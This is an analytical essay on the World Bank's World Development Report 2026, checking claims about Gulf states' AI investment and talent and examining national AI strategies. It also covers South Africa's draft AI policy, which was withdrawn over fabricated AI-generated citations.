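The Saudi claim about investment comes from an endnote in the World Bank report's overview. The note uses the Stanford index to list the 15 countries with the most private investment in AI in 2025. Saudi Arabia is listed tenth, and the UAE is not on the list. The United States attracted $285 billion, more than 20 times as much as second-place China, so Saudi Arabia must have received less than a twentieth of the American total. Tenth place is still respectable for a country of its size. Private investment may be a poor measure for the Gulf states, where governments provide much of the money for AI.

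#### Talent

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both attract AI workers. Chapter 2 of the World Bank report lists Luxembourg, the UAE, Australia, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland as the economies with the highest net inflow of AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025. Because this is a rate, small countries can rank high with a modest inflow. Countries that recruit much of their workforce abroad, as the UAE and Luxembourg do, might also rank high for many other occupations.

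The UAE's supposed first place is a mistake. Ata writes that it "ranked first globally" for net inflows of leading AI authors and inventors, with a score of 2.58. The World Bank team's figures, which exclude China, put at least three countries ahead of it:

| Country | Average monthly net inflow, 2011–24 | Net inflow, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 197 | 26.0 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 5.17 |
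| Saudi Arabia | −1 | 3.08 |
| UAE | 1 | 2.58 |

The error may have come from a translation. A day before Ata's story, *البنك الدولي* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, used an Arabic phrase that can mean either "in first place" or "at the forefront". In the World Bank team's chart, the UAE's earlier average is 1, not −2 as Al Bayan reports, so in 2025 the UAE improved on a small positive number rather than dramatically reversing a loss. Saudi Arabia did go from losing such people to gaining them.

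These "scores" are also counts of people. If the 2025 figures are monthly averages like the earlier ones, as they appear to be, the UAE gained about 31 leading researchers and inventors that year and Saudi Arabia about 37. The United States gained about 312 and already had more than 220,000. The most striking change in the table is the fall in the US figure, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The United States still attracts the most top talent, but its lead has shrunk much faster than the Gulf states' figures have grown.

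#### ChatGPT, government data and Falcon

Ata reports that the UAE is among the ten countries where people use ChatGPT most, relative to the number of internet users. This is plausible for a rich, well-connected country and fits the World Bank team's finding that adoption is highest in high-income countries. However, elsewhere in the report, the team counts users by device and internet address, and warns that this may count a person with several devices more than once. If the ranking uses similar data, it could overstate use in a country where many people own both a phone and a laptop.

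Arab News also reports that the Bank regards Saudi Arabia as a model of government data integration, meaning that agencies can share and combine their records. The praise may be deserved, since scattered records are one of the main obstacles to using AI in government offices. But being named as an example doesn't show that Saudi Arabia integrates data better than other countries.

The UAE's claim to be a maker of AI rests on Falcon, a family of open models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The World Development Report 2026 names Falcon in its overview as a model built from scratch to work better in a local language, Arabic. That puts the UAE on the "advance" path, but the modest InkubaLM is on that path too, and the overview gives no test results showing that Falcon can compete with the best American or Chinese models. Falcon's openness may be more useful to other countries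 than its rank, because developers in poorer Arabic-speaking countries can download and adapt it without paying for the training.

#### What poorer countries can learn from the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are both high-income countries, and the World Bank team lists them as such in a note on its government survey, which both answered. But Al Bayan describes the UAE's approach as the one the Bank recommends to most developing economies, and presents the UAE's participation in the survey as evidence of its role in shaping future policy.

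Some of what the UAE has done would be cheap to copy. According to Ata, it has appointed chief AI officers across its federal agencies, put a single authority in charge of AI, data and digital government, and added AI to its national skills framework. Long-term residence permits for specialists also cost little, though they attract few people to a country that can't offer good salaries and laboratories. A government that still has to connect its schools to the grid would find it much harder to afford training a family of models from scratch.

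Saudi Arabia also had closer ties to the report than most countries. Its minister of communications and information technology, Abdullah Alswaha, sat on the advisory panel, which had no member from the UAE. Saudi institutions hosted consultations, and the World Bank team thanks several Saudi companies and agencies for their input. These ties can't have affected the investment list or the talent figures, which come from outside the Bank. They could have influenced which countries the team chose as examples, so the figures are more reliable evidence than the praise.

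The Swiss business school IMD compared 70 countries in 2026. It ranked Saudi Arabia fourth for carrying out its national AI strategy and for companies' adoption of AI, and second for awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD’s 2026 ranking* (2026). These rankings are for individual indicators, so they don't establish the kingdom's overall position in AI.

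## National AI strategies and South Africa's absence from the map

More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by June 2026, according to the World Bank team's overview. They included more than half of high-income countries but only one of 25 low-income countries, Rwanda. The team concludes that the countries with the most to gain from AI might be the least prepared for it. Its map of countries with strategies leaves out South Africa, one of Africa's largest economies, because the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, according to an accompanying note.

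### What counts as a strategy

The team defines a national AI strategy as a stand-alone, government-led framework that sets out a country's vision and action plan for AI, so a chapter on AI in a general digital plan doesn't count. The team also counted only strategies whose full text it could find online, which excludes any that a government has adopted but not posted. This requirement probably puts low-income countries at a disadvantage, because their governments put less online.

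Rwanda counts as the only low-income country with a strategy partly because the team left out Ethiopia, which also has one. The team excluded Ethiopia because the Bank had not assigned it to an income group in 2025, but lists it as low-income in an endnote on its government survey. On that basis, only two of 26 low-income countries would have a strategy. For Lebanon and Switzerland, the team accepted strategies for particular sectors, although these don't seem to fit its definition.

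According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (2026), the map uses data from Roxana Radu of the University of Oxford, who also wrote a working paper for the Bank. Radu's *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026) already counted more than 80 countries with strategies by mid-2025, so either few countries added one in the following year or the Bank's total is partly out of date. Other researchers report lower numbers, such as the figure of over 60 for 2025 in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025).

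Poorer countries have been catching up. Emerging economies adopted more than half of the new national AI strategies in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*.

### South Africa's draft policy

South Africa lagged behind other economies on AI policy long before it withdrew its draft. Of the 12 economies in Cullen International's *Global trends in AI* (2022), it was the only one without a national AI strategy in February 2022. It was also the only one that had neither adopted nor begun to prepare voluntary guidelines for using AI.

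The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies eventually drafted a policy that built on an earlier framework. The Cabinet approved the draft for public comment at meetings on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the department published it on 10 April with two months for comments, according to the government news agency's *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (SAnews, 2026). The draft included a principle of fairness between generations, under which AI should serve the well-being of both present and future people. Deputy President Paul Mashatile said the policy would set national priorities and norms, with specific strategies for manufacturing, energy, infrastructure, transport and trade.

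Two weeks after publication, News24 reported that some of the draft's references didn't exist. According to iAfrica, at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. TechCentral reported that the fake citations named real journals, and authors who had never written on the topics. Language models often make this kind of error, called a hallucination, because they can produce a plausible reference without looking one up.

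Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication. He said the most plausible explanation was that the department had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He called this "not a mere technical issue", because it had damaged the credibility of the whole document.

When the Department of Home Affairs faced a similar problem that same week, it withdrew only the reference list of a white paper and stood by the text. An initial review had suggested that someone added the references afterwards and that the text didn't cite them. Malatsi could perhaps have done something similar, since six false references don't prove that a policy's proposals are bad. But he had more reason to start again, because his department was asking other people to use AI responsibly.

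### Who was responsible

By 1 May the department had suspended two unnamed officials while it investigated (Moyo, 2026, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*). Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools". On 26 May, Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani appeared before a parliamentary committee. The department said it had traced where the false references may have entered the draft. It planned to appoint outside experts and introduce new controls on its use of AI (Moonstone, *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*). The government also admitted that it had learned of the problem from the press (TechAfrica News, 2026, *Today's Bulletin*).

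Others besides the two officials could have caught the false references, which got past the drafters, the minister and the Cabinet. Malatsi said in September that he had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). But he has also acknowledged that nobody examined the bibliography (Whitehead, 2026, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*).

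Somebody has to look up each reference to find the fake ones, because even thorough comments on a policy's content don't reveal them. Checking 67 references would probably take a day or two. The World Bank team also used AI tools, and in its acknowledgments it thanks a named editor for verifying the report's citations.

### The wait for a new draft

The formal withdrawal came after the announcement. The Cabinet's approval was public by 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the official notice to 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments.

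The drafting team then had until 30 November to finish its work, and the new version is due before the Cabinet by March 2027 (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The public can comment only after that. If the comment period again lasts two months, a final policy is unlikely before the middle of 2027.

The draft will stay unpublished until the Cabinet approves it for comment. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that officials told the parliamentary committee in November that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft. *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy* (Malisa-van der Walt, 2026), an opinion piece published six days after the World Bank report, argues that the new draft must win back public trust. Keeping the draft from Parliament makes that harder. Members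 of Parliament are considering a separate AI law.

### Whether the withdrawal explains the gap on the map

South Africa would probably have had no strategy on the map even if nobody had noticed the false references. The World Bank team puts strategies in preparation, from early consultations to near-final drafts, in a separate category. A draft open for comment until 10 June belongs in that category. To count as having a strategy, South Africa would have had to consider the comments and adopt a final version by the end of June.

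The omission doesn't seem to have drawn much attention in South Africa. Channel Africa's *AI could accelerate developing economies* covers the report's advice and job estimates but doesn't mention the map. Neither does the World Bank abstract that the South African site Polity published. The withdrawal was no longer news in South Africa by August.

Two researchers at South African universities, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, sat on the World Bank report's 17-member academic advisory committee. They were the only members from African universities. An AI institute at the University of Pretoria also hosted one of the report team's consultations.

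### What a published strategy shows

A national AI strategy shows that a government has decided what to say about AI. It may help ministries, companies and donors plan around the same goals, but it doesn't show that anyone has funded the plans or carried them out.

The 25 strategies Radu compared vary widely. Some detail subsidies, tax credits or purchasing rules to encourage AI use, while others barely mention such measures. Most governments plan to fund research and computing power mainly through partnerships with private companies, so the money depends partly on investors. A few strategies devote sections to AI's environmental impact, but the large majority ignore it. Radu compared written strategies, so her results don't show which governments kept their promises. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* examines whether governments' goals match the policy instruments they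 choose, which helps in assessing a plan but doesn't measure its results.

A country's classification can also depend on which document is analysed. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* places the United States in a growth-focused group based on the government's 2025 action plan, while the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would place it in a different group. A map that shows only whether a strategy exists does not capture these differences.

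The World Development Report 2026 offers little evidence that having a national AI strategy brings benefits, even in Rwanda, the obvious place to look for them. According to the overview, the Rwandan government is introducing lessons about AI in secondary schools as part of a broader digital transformation strategy, so the lessons may not be a result of the AI strategy. They are also too new to show what students have learned. The Rwandan trial of AI eye screening doesn't show that the strategy made a difference either.

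Sierra Leone has no AI strategy by the team's count, but some of the report's best evidence comes from its distribution of medicines and its chatbot for teachers. Switzerland, which has only a sector strategy, attracts many AI workers for its size. A country can evidently use AI well, or attract people who build it, without a national strategy.

In one South African study, people who received AI-assisted fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months got better at recognizing new misinformation. South Africa and Rwanda can't be compared directly on this evidence, because neither country answered the core part of the World Bank's government survey.

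Governments would learn more from a broader measure than from the map. A World Bank blog post describes research based on an index of AI preparedness, which includes human capital, innovation, and regulation and ethics. The researchers compare each country's score with the score they would expect given the complexity of its economy. Rich countries dominate the top of the index, but some countries score higher than expected, and others could study what those countries did.

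While South Africa waits, companies don't know what rules to expect, and ministries may buy systems that don't work together. The government can apply existing laws in the meantime, as the World Bank team recommends, but those laws won't determine which projects get public money.

### Who coordinates the ministries

A strategy also needs someone to carry it out, a problem the World Bank team discusses in a short essay, "Overcoming Government Fragmentation in AI Policy". Health, education and finance ministries each have their own budgets and data, and an official who shares them may do the work while another ministry gets the benefit. A regulator that looks at only one industry may also miss a risk that affects several.

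Some countries have set up a dedicated AI agency. The last column below is calculated from the team's percentages and sample sizes:

| Country group | Countries in the sample | Share with an AI agency | Number with an AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Lower-middle-income | 38 | 29% | 11 |
| Upper-middle-income | 49 | 24% | 12 |
| High-income | 69 | 39% | 27 |

The team writes that richer countries are generally more likely to have such an agency, but lower-middle-income countries are slightly more likely to have one than upper-middle-income countries. Most rich countries have none. The team also warns that a new agency can be expensive, overlap with existing ministries and achieve little if it lacks money and staff.

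It recommends dividing the work instead. A central body sets common standards and settles disputes, while ministries and regulators handle AI in their own fields. The central body can be the president's or prime minister's office, which has authority but may lack time and technical staff. It can also be a lead ministry, which knows the subject but may struggle to direct ministries of equal rank, or a council of ministers, which is cheap but often slow.

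Singapore has the most complete system of the team's three examples. Its digital ministry sets the strategy, a board within the ministry manages AI governance, and the financial, competition and data protection authorities apply the principles in their own areas. Egypt created a national AI council in 2019, but its data protection centre, which has to act on the council's decisions, began work only in late 2025. Bangladesh's national AI policy for 2026–2030 was still a draft when the team wrote its report, but ministries were already using AI in agriculture and health. They could build on more than a decade of work to put public services online.

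The case for this model is plausible, but the report's examples describe how governments are organized without showing what they achieved. Singapore also has money and skilled officials that most countries lack, so its success with AI may have little to do with how its government is organized.

Better coordination probably wouldn't have saved South Africa's draft. The country had a lead department, and the Cabinet, which brings all the ministries together, approved the text. The department and the Cabinet may each have assumed that someone else had checked the references. A council of ministers could easily have made the same assumption, unless it had assigned one person to check them.
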